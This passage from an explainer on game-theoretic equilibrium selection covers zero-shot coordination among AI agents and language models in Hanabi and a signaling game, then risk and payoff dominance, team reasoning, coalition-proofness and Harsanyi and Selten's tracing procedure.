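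More recently, Forkel and colleagues reduced that loss in Hanabi by giving agents a larger reward for keeping their choices random during training, which discourages them from settling early on an arbitrary convention. Using a standard learning method and no information about the game's symmetries, separately trained agents achieved nearly perfect cross-play, a new record. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, the randomness needed to make every training run reach the same strategy also made that strategy extremely poor.

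These tests mostly pair agents trained with the same code, but real partners may come from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore built 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai. They discarded the 11 whose agents did badly even with their own training partners, so that weak play wouldn't distort the comparison. Agents from the other 11 scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. All the implementations used the same basic learning algorithm, so the result may not extend to developers whose methods differ more.

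### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Playing with people is a harder test, because they have their own conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online site, then tested other agents by having them play with these stand-ins. A game scored 0 if the team made three mistakes.

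| Agent paired with a human stand-in | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human stand-in | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a varied population | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of a small set of human games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came close to the human stand-ins without using any human data. Other-Play's median is much higher than its mean, which suggests that many games went well and a smaller number went very badly. The imitation agent predicted human moves better than any other agent in the table except the stand-ins, so it had largely learned the right conventions. It failed instead because it played weakly, since agents that only imitate do badly in positions missing from their examples.

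The population-trained agent had practiced with 144 versions of other agents, yet it did no better than Other-Play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise argue that training with more varied partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They instead vary the game by blocking some of its states during training, and report better results with unfamiliar partners, including people. Agents can also adapt during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) found, in a study with 119 participants, that teams scored higher with an agent that modeled its partner's strategy than with either of two earlier agents.

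Language models can play such games from a written description, without special training. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in Hanabi. The best averaged between 15 and 18 points, depending on the instructions, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Teams that combined a weaker and a stronger model scored between teams made up of only the weaker model and teams made up of only the stronger one. Clashing conventions would tend to make mixed teams score below both, so weak play probably accounts for most of the shortfall.

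In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of mismatches in a smaller version of Hanabi, where most failures occurred because one model assumed a convention that the other was not using. The rules may explain part of the difference, since a single mistake ended this version of the game with a score of 0, while Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep the points they had earned.

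Hayler and colleagues also used a simpler game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can signal without penalty by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the players have not agreed what the light means. She can also remove the wall between them for a deduction of 5, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small payoff. If Bob understands the signal with probability p and otherwise guesses wrong, signaling has an expected payoff of 20p − 10, which is higher than the payoff from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4.

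Many models signaled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat. This worked with its own copies but not with GPT-5.2, which in one game took the light to mean a dog, so the two models were playing different equilibria. Grok 4.1 Fast played weakly. It turned the light on for both animals, so its signal carried no information even for a copy of itself, and pairs of copies averaged −0.75. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but did in 74% of trials at its highest.

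Pairs of different models did better when given a short written principle to avoid any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. They then consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. But the same principle lowered scores when the game lasted ten rounds, long enough for partners to establish a code as they played. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies averaged about 83 points without the principle and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast copies about 96, but both took the safe option in every round and earned 50 when they were given it.

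## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The stag equilibrium pays each hunter 2 more than the rabbit equilibrium, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gives up 7. Harsanyi and Selten made these considerations into separate criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. It risk-dominates the other if it is less risky for players who are unsure which will be played. In the stag hunt, the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the rabbit equilibrium is risk-dominant. Harsanyi changed his mind about which criterion should take priority.

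### Measuring risk in two-by-two games

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and that (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict equilibria. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what that player would lose by switching while the other stays put. For the first player at (A, A), it is

L₁(A) = u₁(A, A) − u₁(B, A).

The other three losses, L₂(A), L₁(B) and L₂(B), have matching definitions. The equilibrium (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) if

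L₁(A) × L₂(A) > L₁(B) × L₂(B).

In the stag hunt, each hunter's deviation loss is 9 − 8 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 7 − 0 = 7 at the rabbit equilibrium. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 49, so the rabbit equilibrium risk-dominates, even though the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates.

The product rule is equivalent to a comparison of how confident the players need to be. The first player does better with A if the second chooses A with a probability above

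p₁ = L₁(B) / (L₁(A) + L₁(B)).

The second player has a similar threshold, p₂. The equilibrium (A, A) risk-dominates exactly when p₁ + p₂ < 1. To get from this condition to the product rule, rewrite it as p₁ < 1 − p₂, which is

L₁(B) / (L₁(A) + L₁(B)) < L₂(A) / (L₂(A) + L₂(B)).

Multiplying out and canceling the term that appears on both sides leaves L₁(B) × L₂(B) < L₁(A) × L₂(A). In the stag hunt, each player's threshold is 7/8 for hunting stag and 1/8 for hunting rabbits, so the two players' thresholds add up to 1.75 for stag and 0.25 for rabbits. When both players face the same payoffs, as they do here, the risk-dominant option is simply the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, stag yields 4.5 and rabbits yield 7.5.

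Areas in a square with sides of length 1 show the same comparison. Each point in the square represents a pair of probabilities, one for each hunter's chance of hunting stag. Hunting stag is the best reply for both hunters where both probabilities exceed 7/8, which covers 1/64 of the square. Hunting rabbits is the best reply for both where both probabilities are below 7/8, which covers 49/64. In the remaining 14/64, the best reply is stag for one hunter and rabbits for the other. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger area, here the one where both hunt rabbits.

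Risk dominance can also decide between equilibria when neither is better for both players. In the ordinary battle of the sexes it does not, because the products are 2 × 1 and 1 × 2. But it does in Nash's 1951 example with penalties for failing to match:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| Bottom | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The deviation losses are 5 and 6 at (Top, Left) and 3 and 2 at (Bottom, Right). The products of the two losses are 30 and 6, so (Top, Left) risk-dominates (Bottom, Right). Nash reported a tendency toward (Top, Left) in his tests.

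### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten first defined risk dominance by the product rule, then showed that four axioms lead to the same rule. As van Damme states them, they are:

1. Completeness: either one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does, and only one of these is true.
2. Symmetry: if the game treats both players alike, and one prefers the first equilibrium while the other prefers the second, neither equilibrium dominates.
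3. Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the same equilibrium dominates in both.
4. Payoff monotonicity: if an equilibrium dominates or ties, and one player's payoff there rises while all other payoffs stay the same, that equilibrium dominates.

The stag hunt shows how the axioms work together, starting from a different game. In this game, two players get 7 and 1 if both choose stag, 1 and 7 if both choose rabbits, and 0 each if they choose differently. This is a battle of the sexes with larger stakes, so neither equilibrium dominates, by symmetry. If the first player's payoff for both choosing rabbits rises from 1 to 49, the rabbit equilibrium dominates, by monotonicity.

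In this new game, the first player should choose rabbits if the second does so with probability above 1/8, because 49 × 1/8 equals 7 × 7/8. The second player's threshold is also 1/8, because 7 × 1/8 equals 1 × 7/8. The stag hunt has the same thresholds, so the two games have the same best replies. By best-reply invariance, the rabbit equilibrium must be risk-dominant in the stag hunt too.

The general proof uses the same steps. Best-reply invariance means that only a game's two thresholds matter. Any game whose thresholds add up to 1 has the same thresholds as some version of the battle of the sexes, so symmetry makes it a tie. Raising a player's payoff at (A, A) lowers that player's threshold for choosing A, so monotonicity favors (A, A) when the sum is below 1 and (B, B) when it is above 1.

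### Changing the payoffs but not the best replies

Best-reply invariance is the axiom that a supporter of payoff dominance has to reject. To see why, subtract 8 from each hunter's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag:

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rabbits | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

The subtraction depends only on the partner's choice, so it leaves every best reply unchanged. The deviation losses are still 1 and 7, so the rabbit equilibrium still risk-dominates. It now also payoff-dominates, because it gives each player 7, compared with 1 in the other equilibrium.

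The new table shows a Hi-Lo game, in which two players want to match and both prefer the same match. Almost anyone would choose rabbits in it. If only best replies matter, players should choose rabbits in the original stag hunt for the same reason.

A supporter of payoff dominance can answer that the subtraction matters because it changes how each hunter's choice affects the other. In the original game, hunting stag always helps the partner. It raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 9 if the partner also hunts stag, and from 7 to 8 if the partner hunts rabbits. In the new game, hunting stag lowers the payoff of a partner who hunts rabbits from 7 to 0. Best replies don't reflect these effects because they depend only on what each player can gain by changing their own choice. The disagreement is therefore about whether rational players should consider only their own best replies or also what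 would be best for them as a group.

### Harsanyi and Selten's priority, and Harsanyi's reversal

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance absolute priority in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria. They used risk dominance only when neither equilibrium was better for both players. Gold and Colman (2018) summarize the reasoning in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. On this view, risk matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is best for everyone, it is obvious what they should do, and rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality.

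This argument is circular. The better equilibrium is a safe choice only if each player is confident that the other also considers it obvious, and in the stag hunt that confidence has to exceed 7/8. Giving payoff dominance absolute priority also means ignoring risk, however large. If a lone stag hunter lost 1,000 instead of getting 0, hunting stag would make sense only for someone at least 99.9% sure that the partner would do the same, yet payoff dominance would still select it for an extra 2.

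Relying on risk dominance alone is awkward too, because it can reject an equilibrium that pays both players twice as much. If hunting stag together paid 14 each and hunting rabbits together paid 7, the products of the deviation losses would be 36 for stag and 49 for rabbits. Risk dominance would still favor rabbits, although a hunter would need to be only 54% sure of the partner hunting stag to prefer doing the same.

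Harsanyi and Selten expressed doubts in the book's postscript after considering an argument by Aumann. He had pointed out that a hunter learns nothing from a partner's promise to hunt stag, because the partner benefits if the hunter hunts stag, whether or not the promise is sincere. Harsanyi and Selten concluded that free communication might not help players reach the better equilibrium. Players would reach it only if payoff dominance was already "part of the rationality concept they are using". The theory therefore had to include payoff dominance as a separate principle. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten regarded this as an unsatisfactory stopgap.

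Aumann's argument later persuaded Harsanyi to drop the principle. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, then selects the most likely one. The theory compares all the equilibria at once to find the least risky, regardless of whether another gives every player a higher payoff.

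Aumann's argument does not by itself justify this change. It shows that talk cannot create trust between hunters who lack it, but hunters who already accept payoff dominance, and know that they both do, do not need to talk. Getting from Aumann's argument to Harsanyi's later position requires a further premise, that a theory of rational choice should not assume trust it cannot explain.

Other research derives risk dominance instead of assuming it. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived it from slight uncertainty about the payoffs. Olcina and Urbano derived it from a model of introspection in which players begin with imprecise beliefs about each other and gradually refine them. These results support risk dominance for players who start out unsure, but they do not refute the view that rational players would never be unsure in a stag hunt. Laboratory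 players often fail to reach the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues cite this as support for Harsanyi's later view, but it could also be because those players were not fully rational or did not trust each other to be.

### Can one hunter justify hunting stag?

A hunter has a reason to hunt stag only if the partner can be expected to do the same. The partner is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Gold and Colman conclude that the standard assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to hunt stag, even if both know that they would be better off hunting it together.

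The same circularity appears in Hi-Lo games, where it is much harder to accept. Two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is a best reply only if the other player chooses High, so the standard assumptions do not rule out Low. Yet virtually everyone chooses High in experiments, and it seems absurd to call Low equally reasonable. This suggests that the standard assumptions leave out part of what it means to be rational.

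One proposed solution is to treat the other player's options as equally likely when there is no reason to favor either. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low has 1/2. Gold and Colman object that the other player can reason the same way and will therefore choose High with certainty, which contradicts the assumption of equal probabilities. A defender could reply that the equal probabilities are a first guess, and that learning the other player will choose High strengthens the case for High. But the same reasoning leads to rabbits in the stag hunt, since rabbits are the better reply to equal probabilities and an even better reply to a partner who has reasoned this way. The argument therefore supports risk dominance and does not justify choosing stag.

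Caring about the partner can reduce the problem, but it does not remove it either. Suppose the payoffs in the stag hunt measured only each hunter's own catch, and each hunter wanted to maximize the average of the two catches. Both would then value a mismatch at (0 + 8)/2 = 4. The deviation losses would be 5 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the rabbit equilibrium, so stag would risk-dominate by 25 to 9. A hunter would need to be only 37.5% sure that the partner would hunt stag. But both hunting rabbits would still be an equilibrium. In a Hi-Lo game, the players always get the same amount, so caring about each other changes nothing.

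### Reasoning as a team

Gold and Colman defend a different solution, team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect my partner to do?" The player finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and then does their part in it. In the stag hunt, the best combination is for both to hunt stag. The reasoning is no longer circular because the players compare whole combinations and do not first need to predict each other's choices.

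This works smoothly if it is common knowledge that both players reason as a team. Bacharach also considered players who are unsure whether the others do. For example, suppose each hunter independently reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise hunts rabbits. If team members hunt stag, the average payoff per hunter is

9w² + 4 × 2w(1 − w) + 7(1 − w)² = 7 − 6w + 8w².

This is higher than the 7 they would get by always hunting rabbits only if w is above 3/4. Team reasoning lowers the required confidence from 7/8 to 3/4 because a team member also counts the partner's payoff, but it does not remove the risk.

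Under team reasoning, both players in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate if that gives them the highest total payoff, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten did not want to go this far, and applied payoff dominance only to choices among equilibria.

It also leaves open why a player should think as a member of a team. Gold and Colman doubt that rationality alone can require this, and suggest that morality may be a more promising basis. A hunter can justify hunting stag by identifying with the pair and being confident enough that the partner does too. A hunter who asks only what is best for themselves needs other evidence about the partner to justify the same choice.

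### When a better agreement unravels

With three or more players, anyone who appeals to collective rationality must also decide which groups to consider. An agreement may be good for everyone, but two of the players may be able to do even better by breaking it together. Van Damme gives an example in which a third player first decides whether to end the game, which gives everyone 1, or to let the first two play. If they play, the three players' payoffs are:

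| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the third player lets the other two play and they both choose A, so everyone gets 2. In another, the third player ends the game because the other two would probably choose B, and everyone gets 1. The first equilibrium payoff-dominates the second. But once the third player has let them play, the other two can both gain by switching to B together, and neither would then want to switch back alone. A third player who foresees this will end the game, so everyone gets 1 even if they had agreed to play the first equilibrium.

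The argument does not depend on who moves first. If all three players chose at the same time, the first two could still secretly agree to switch to B. Payoff dominance selects A when applied to the whole group but B when applied only to the first two players.

Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proofness in 1987 to take such side agreements into account. In a one-player game, any choice that maximizes the player's payoff is coalition-proof. In a larger game, a coalition-proof agreement must meet two conditions. First, for every smaller group, the group's part of the agreement must be coalition-proof in the game that remains when everyone else keeps to the agreement. Second, no other agreement that meets the first condition would give every player more.

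With two players, the smaller groups are single players, so the agreements that pass the test are the Nash equilibria. The stag equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof and the rabbit equilibrium is not. In the three-player game, the agreement on A fails because the first two players would abandon it for B. Ending the game passes if the first two would have chosen B. It is then coalition-proof, even though it gives everyone less than the agreement on A.

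The test for coalition-proof equilibrium ignores a group's side agreement if some of its members would break it in turn. Aumann's earlier concept of strong equilibrium (1959) is stricter because it rules out any agreement that some group could improve on for all its members, even if the improvement would not last. No agreement in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies it. Mutual betrayal fails because both players would gain if they both cooperated, and every other outcome fails because at least one player would gain by betraying the other. Coalition-proof equilibria always exist in two-player games but not in all larger ones. Van Damme prefers to include the players' opportunities to talk and cooperate as moves in the game, rather than build joint deviations into the definition of a solution.

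## Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for finding one solution

Payoff dominance and risk dominance each compare two equilibria, but a game can have dozens of equilibria and more than two players. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) therefore built both criteria into a longer procedure meant to select a single equilibrium in every finite game. They applied it to bargaining and to trade between one seller and several buyers, among other problems.

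Van Damme derives the theory from three requirements. The theory must recommend exactly one strategy to each player. The recommendation must be self-enforcing, so that a player who knows it cannot gain by departing from it. Finally, the theory must apply to every game, using only the game's mathematical structure and not its setting or the players' history.

The third demand excludes customs, past behavior and the names of the options. In the meeting game, the station and the library are mathematically identical, so the theory cannot favor either. Since it must still give one solution, its solution is for each friend to toss a coin.

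### Simplifying the game

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure begins by assuming that a player who intends one option takes each of the others by accident with a small probability ε. They then solve this altered game and find what the solution approaches as ε shrinks to zero. This removes fragile equilibria, as trembling-hand perfection does. In games with several moves, a player can make a separate mistake at each one, so play has some chance of reaching every part of the game.

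Next, Harsanyi and Selten split the game into parts. A group of players forms a cell if outsiders can affect the group's payoffs only by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Neither change affects anyone's best reply, so the group's part has its own solution. Take the three-player game from the previous section, in which the third player either ends the game for 1 each or lets the first two choose between A and B. Suppose the third player ends the game with probability e. Each of the first two then expects

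e × 1 + (1 − e) × (their payoff from choosing between A and B).

Because mistakes are possible, e stays below 1, so the first two players form a cell. B is better for both of them, so it is the solution of their cell. The third player then gets 1 from ending the game and 0 from letting the others play, and so ends it.

The third step removes inferior options. An option is inferior if some other option is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to further beliefs. Suppose a player in the stag hunt could also toss a coin to decide what to hunt. This would yield 8.5 on average if the partner hunts stag and 3.5 if the partner hunts rabbits. Tossing the coin is a best reply only if the partner hunts stag with probability exactly 7/8, while hunting stag is a best reply at 7/8 and at every higher probability, so Harsanyi and Selten remove the coin toss.

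Harsanyi and Selten also merge a player's duplicate options. They replace two options that have the same consequences for everyone with a single option that uses each half the time. They do the same with two options that differ only in their consequences for other players.

That last rule can leave both players worse off than they would be in another equilibrium. In Nash's game where each player's choice affects only the other's payoff, the procedure has both choose at random. Each then has an expected payoff of 1/2, although both get 1 in one of the equilibria. Payoff dominance would have favored the better equilibrium, but the procedure applies it only after this step.

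Deleting an option can make it possible to split the game further, so Harsanyi and Selten repeat these steps until nothing changes.

### The tracing procedure

The remaining steps rely on the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi published in 1975. It starts with a guess about how each player will behave and gradually turns the guesses into an equilibrium. Let pᵢ be the guess about player i, expressed as a mixed strategy. For every t between 0 and 1, define a new game in which player i's payoff is

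uᵢᵗ(s) = t·uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

Here s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and p₋ᵢ for the initial guesses about them. At t = 0, each player chooses a best reply to the guesses. At t = 1, the guesses no longer matter and the players face the original game. The procedure finds the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it as t changes until it reaches an equilibrium at t = 1. Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, describe this as players gradually giving less weight to their initial beliefs. This adjustment happens in the players' reasoning before they act.

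In the stag hunt, mixing the payoffs in this way is equivalent to mixing probabilities. At each t, a hunter acts as if the partner will hunt stag with probability

(1 − t) × (initial guess about the partner) + t × (probability in the partner's current plan).

As before, hunting stag is better if this probability is above 7/8.

Suppose the initial guess is that player 1 will hunt stag with probability 1/2 and that player 2 will certainly hunt stag. Player 1 then plans to hunt stag, and player 2 plans to hunt rabbits. As t rises, both give more weight to the other's plan. Player 1's probability that player 2 will hunt stag falls from 1 to 1 − t, which reaches 7/8 at t = 1/8. Player 2's probability that player 1 will hunt stag rises from 1/2 to (1 − t)/2 + t, which reaches 7/8 only at t = 3/4. Player 1 therefore switches to rabbits before player 2 would switch to stag. Since both now plan to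 hunt rabbits, neither has a reason to change again, and the trace ends at the rabbit equilibrium.

This result depends on both players adjusting at the same rate. If player 2 had reached t = 3/4 before player 1 reached t = 1/8, player 2 would have switched to stag, and both would have hunted stag. Harsanyi and Selten's formula uses the same t for everyone, but rationality does not obviously require two people to revise their beliefs at the same rate.

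### Starting guesses and risk dominance

The initial guesses also affect the result, so Harsanyi and Selten need a rule for choosing them. To compare two equilibria, they imagine that each player assigns probability z to the first being the solution and 1 − z to the second, then chooses a best reply. The other players don't know z, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

In the stag hunt, let z be the probability a hunter assigns to the solution being that both hunt stag. The hunter will hunt stag if z is above 7/8. Since z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the initial guess is that each hunter will hunt stag with probability 1/8. Given this guess, both plan to hunt rabbits. As t rises, the probability each assigns to the other hunting stag falls from 1/8 toward 0, and the trace ends at the rabbit equilibrium.

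Harsanyi and Selten use this method to define risk dominance in general. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if the trace starting from these guesses ends at the first. If the trace ends at neither, neither dominates. In two-by-two games, this definition agrees with the rule that compares products of deviation losses.

The general definition also covers larger groups. Van Damme considers a stag hunt with n players, each of whom can take a safe payoff x between 0 and 1 or join the hunt. Hunters get 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. A player who believes with probability z that everyone else will join should do so if z is above x. The initial guess is therefore that each player will join with probability 1 − x. The chance that all the others join is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, so the equilibrium in which everyone joins is risk-dominant if

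(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

With two players, the safe payoff must be below 0.5. The limit falls to about 0.38 with three players and 0.18 with ten. Slight uncertainty about the payoffs changes these limits when there are more than two players.

In forming these guesses, each player assumes that the others will either all join or all stay out. According to van Damme, Werner Güth objected in 1985 that this can misrepresent the strategic situation, and proposed an independent probability for each opponent. The change can reverse the result. With three players and a safe payoff of 0.3, Harsanyi and Selten's guess is that each player joins with probability 0.7. Both of the others then join with probability 0.49, so joining is worthwhile. With Güth's method, a player joins only if the product of the two opponents' probabilities exceeds 0.3, which has a probability of about 0.34. Both of the others then join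 with a probability of only about 0.11, and everyone takes the safe payoff.

### When the path divides

The version of tracing described so far, called linear, leads to exactly one equilibrium for almost all games and initial guesses, but sometimes the path divides. Suppose the initial guess about player 1 in the stag hunt is 6/7 instead of 1/2, while the guess about player 2 is still 1. Both players are then ready to switch at t = 1/8. From there, one path leads to both hunting stag, another to both hunting rabbits, and a third to the mixed equilibrium.

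Harsanyi's logarithmic version was meant to choose one path in such cases. It adds the term

η(1 − t)αᵢ × Σ ln sᵢ(a)

to player i's payoff. The sum is over player i's options, and sᵢ(a) is the probability of option a. The number αᵢ is the most that player i can ever gain by changing strategy, which is 7 in the stag hunt, and η is a small positive number. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so players always give every option some chance. This makes the equilibrium at t = 0 unique, even if several options are equally good replies to the initial guesses. For each η, the procedure follows a path from this equilibrium toward t = 1. It then finds the limit of the endpoints as η shrinks to zero.

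Harsanyi and Selten believed that these instructions always led to one equilibrium. Stephen Schanuel, Leo Simon and William Zame found a gap in the argument, which van Damme describes. For some values of η, the continuation might not form a single curve, and the endpoints might not approach a limit. In 1991, they proved that only finitely many values of η can cause these problems. For all other values, exactly one analytic curve continues from the starting point, and the endpoints approach a limit. An analytic curve is so smooth that any short stretch determines the rest, so the procedure can follow it through a crossing. The resulting equilibrium is the same as the linear version's whenever the linear version gives a single answer.

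### Choosing among the candidates

Harsanyi and Selten draw up a list of candidate solutions from the game's smallest formations. A formation gives each player a set of options that contains all of that player's best replies to any belief about what the others will choose from their sets. Every strict equilibrium is a formation with one option per player. The smallest formations in the stag hunt are its two pure equilibria, so these are the candidates. If a smallest formation contains several options for a player, Harsanyi and Selten find its candidate by tracing, starting with all its options equally likely.

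Harsanyi and Selten then eliminate the candidates that others dominate most strongly, and repeat this until no more can be eliminated. Payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance, so in the stag hunt, their 1988 theory selects the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag, even though the tracing procedure leads to the one in which both hunt rabbits.

If several candidates remain tied, Harsanyi and Selten average the tied candidates' strategies, trace a path from the average, and replace those candidates with the resulting equilibrium. They also restore the candidates eliminated in the last round, then compare again.

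This rule solves the lever game, in which two strangers are paid only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and the last pays 0.9. The procedure first eliminates the 0.9 lever because the others pay more. The other nine are tied, so the procedure replaces them with the equilibrium in which both players choose among them at random, which pays each player only 1/9 on average. It then restores the 0.9 lever to the list and selects it by payoff dominance. Other-Play training leads to the same choice.

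### The verdict on the battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, the candidates are "both go to the ballet" and "both go to the boxing match". Neither dominates the other by either criterion, so they are tied. The procedure then traces a path from their average, in which each player goes to each event with probability 1/2.

At first, each player plans to go to their own favorite event. As t rises, the probability each assigns to the other being there falls to (1 − t)/2. It reaches the critical value of 1/3 for both players at the same time, when t = 1/3, so the linear path divides. The logarithmic version treats the two players alike, so it must end at the mixed equilibrium, the only one that also treats them alike.

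The result follows from the three demands alone. If the players trade places and the events trade names, the game is unchanged, but "both go to the ballet" becomes "both go to the boxing match". A theory that depends only on the game's structure therefore cannot select one of these outcomes without also selecting the other, and since it may select only one solution, it can select neither.

The mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of only 2/3, less than either player gets in either pure equilibrium. The players would do slightly better if each tossed a fair coin, which would give them 3/4 on average. But that is not an equilibrium, because a player who knew the other was tossing a coin would go to their own favorite and expect 1.

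The theory identifies the best that two perfectly symmetrical players can do without outside help if neither is to have a reason to deviate. Real couples, however, are rarely so symmetrical. They may remember who chose last time or follow a custom about whose turn it is. Harsanyi and Selten's third demand makes this information irrelevant unless it is already part of the game.

### Objections to the theory

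Van Damme points out that duplicating a strategy can change the solution. Suppose the first player can take a large prize or press a left or right button, and the second player gets 1 for guessing which button the first pressed. The first player will take the prize, so the guess matters only if the first player makes a mistake. Left and right are equally likely mistakes, so the second player has no reason to prefer either guess. But if the first player has two identical left buttons, pressing left by mistake is twice as likely as pressing right, and the second player should guess left. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure merges the two left buttons only after assigning probabilities to the mistakes.

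If there really are two buttons, a clumsy player might well be twice as likely to hit one of them. But the number of options often depends on how someone describes the game, and this reply gives no reason why the solution should depend on that. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) instead requires that adding irrelevant strategies or players make no difference. It combines this requirement with backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning. But its solutions are sets of equilibria, and a game may have more than one solution, so it gives up Harsanyi and Selten's first demand.

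Risk dominance can also go around in a circle. The following game has three strict equilibria on the diagonal.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| C | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If only A and B are possible, each player's deviation loss is 3 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B), so A risk-dominates B by 9 to 1. Likewise, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. Harsanyi and Selten knew that such cycles could occur, and their rule for ties still produces an answer, which here is to choose among A, B and C at random. Each player's expected payoff is then 5/3, compared with 3 in each of the three pure equilibria. Harsanyi's 1995 theory avoids pairwise cycles by comparing all the equilibria at once, but it still cannot distinguish between A, B and C because they play identical roles in the game.

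Another objection concerns what players can learn from earlier moves. Suppose the first player in the battle of the sexes can take 1.5 instead of playing. A player who turns this down presumably expects to get 2 at the ballet, and the second player could infer this by what is called forward induction. Harsanyi and Selten rule out this inference because their theory solves the battle of the sexes in the same way however the players reached it. Under that solution, playing is worth 2/3 to the first player, who should therefore take the 1.5. If the first player plays anyway, the second must treat it as a mistake. Van Damme regards both views as coherent but incompatible. If the second player had been the one to turn down 1.5, forward induction would favor boxing, so the solution must depend on the context in any theory that uses forward induction.

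The theory also helps only if the players know it, accept it, and know that they both do. If one hunter follows the 1988 theory and the other follows Harsanyi's 1995 theory, the first hunts stag and gets 0, while the second hunts rabbits and gets 8. Harsanyi and Selten can reply that their theory describes fully rational players, who would all find the correct theory. But that requires a single correct theory, and their disagreement over payoff dominance suggests that careful reasoning may not lead everyone to the same one. Without a proof that the theory is uniquely rational, it works like any other convention, and a much simpler rule would work just as well if everyone followed it.

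### The difficulty of computing the solution

Even players who accept the theory may be unable to work out its answer. In *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, Herings and Peeters (2006) compare methods that follow a path to an equilibrium with a walk through a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. The visitor comes in through the only entrance and can never turn back. Entering the same room twice would require a third door, so the visitor must eventually reach a room with no other door. These dead ends represent equilibria.

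It is easy to check that a given set of strategies is an equilibrium. It is much harder to check that it is the one selected by linear tracing, because the path to that equilibrium may have an enormous number of steps. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the selected equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, even with only two players. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for all such problems.

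Goldberg and colleagues also showed that t can reverse direction exponentially many times along the path. This makes it harder to interpret t as the players' growing confidence in each other's plans, because in such a game they would have to lose and regain that confidence over and over before reaching the solution.

These results concern the worst cases, and many games are much easier to solve. Herings and van den Elzen's algorithm works with any number of players. It divides the strategy space into pieces and replaces the curved path with a straight segment in each one. Making the pieces small enough brings this approximation as close to the true path as desired. For small games, the whole theory is practical enough to use as a benchmark. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) used it to pick one equilibrium in each of 1,500 new games. On average, AI agents designed to imitate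 human reasoning assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as these equilibria did.

### Later versions of tracing

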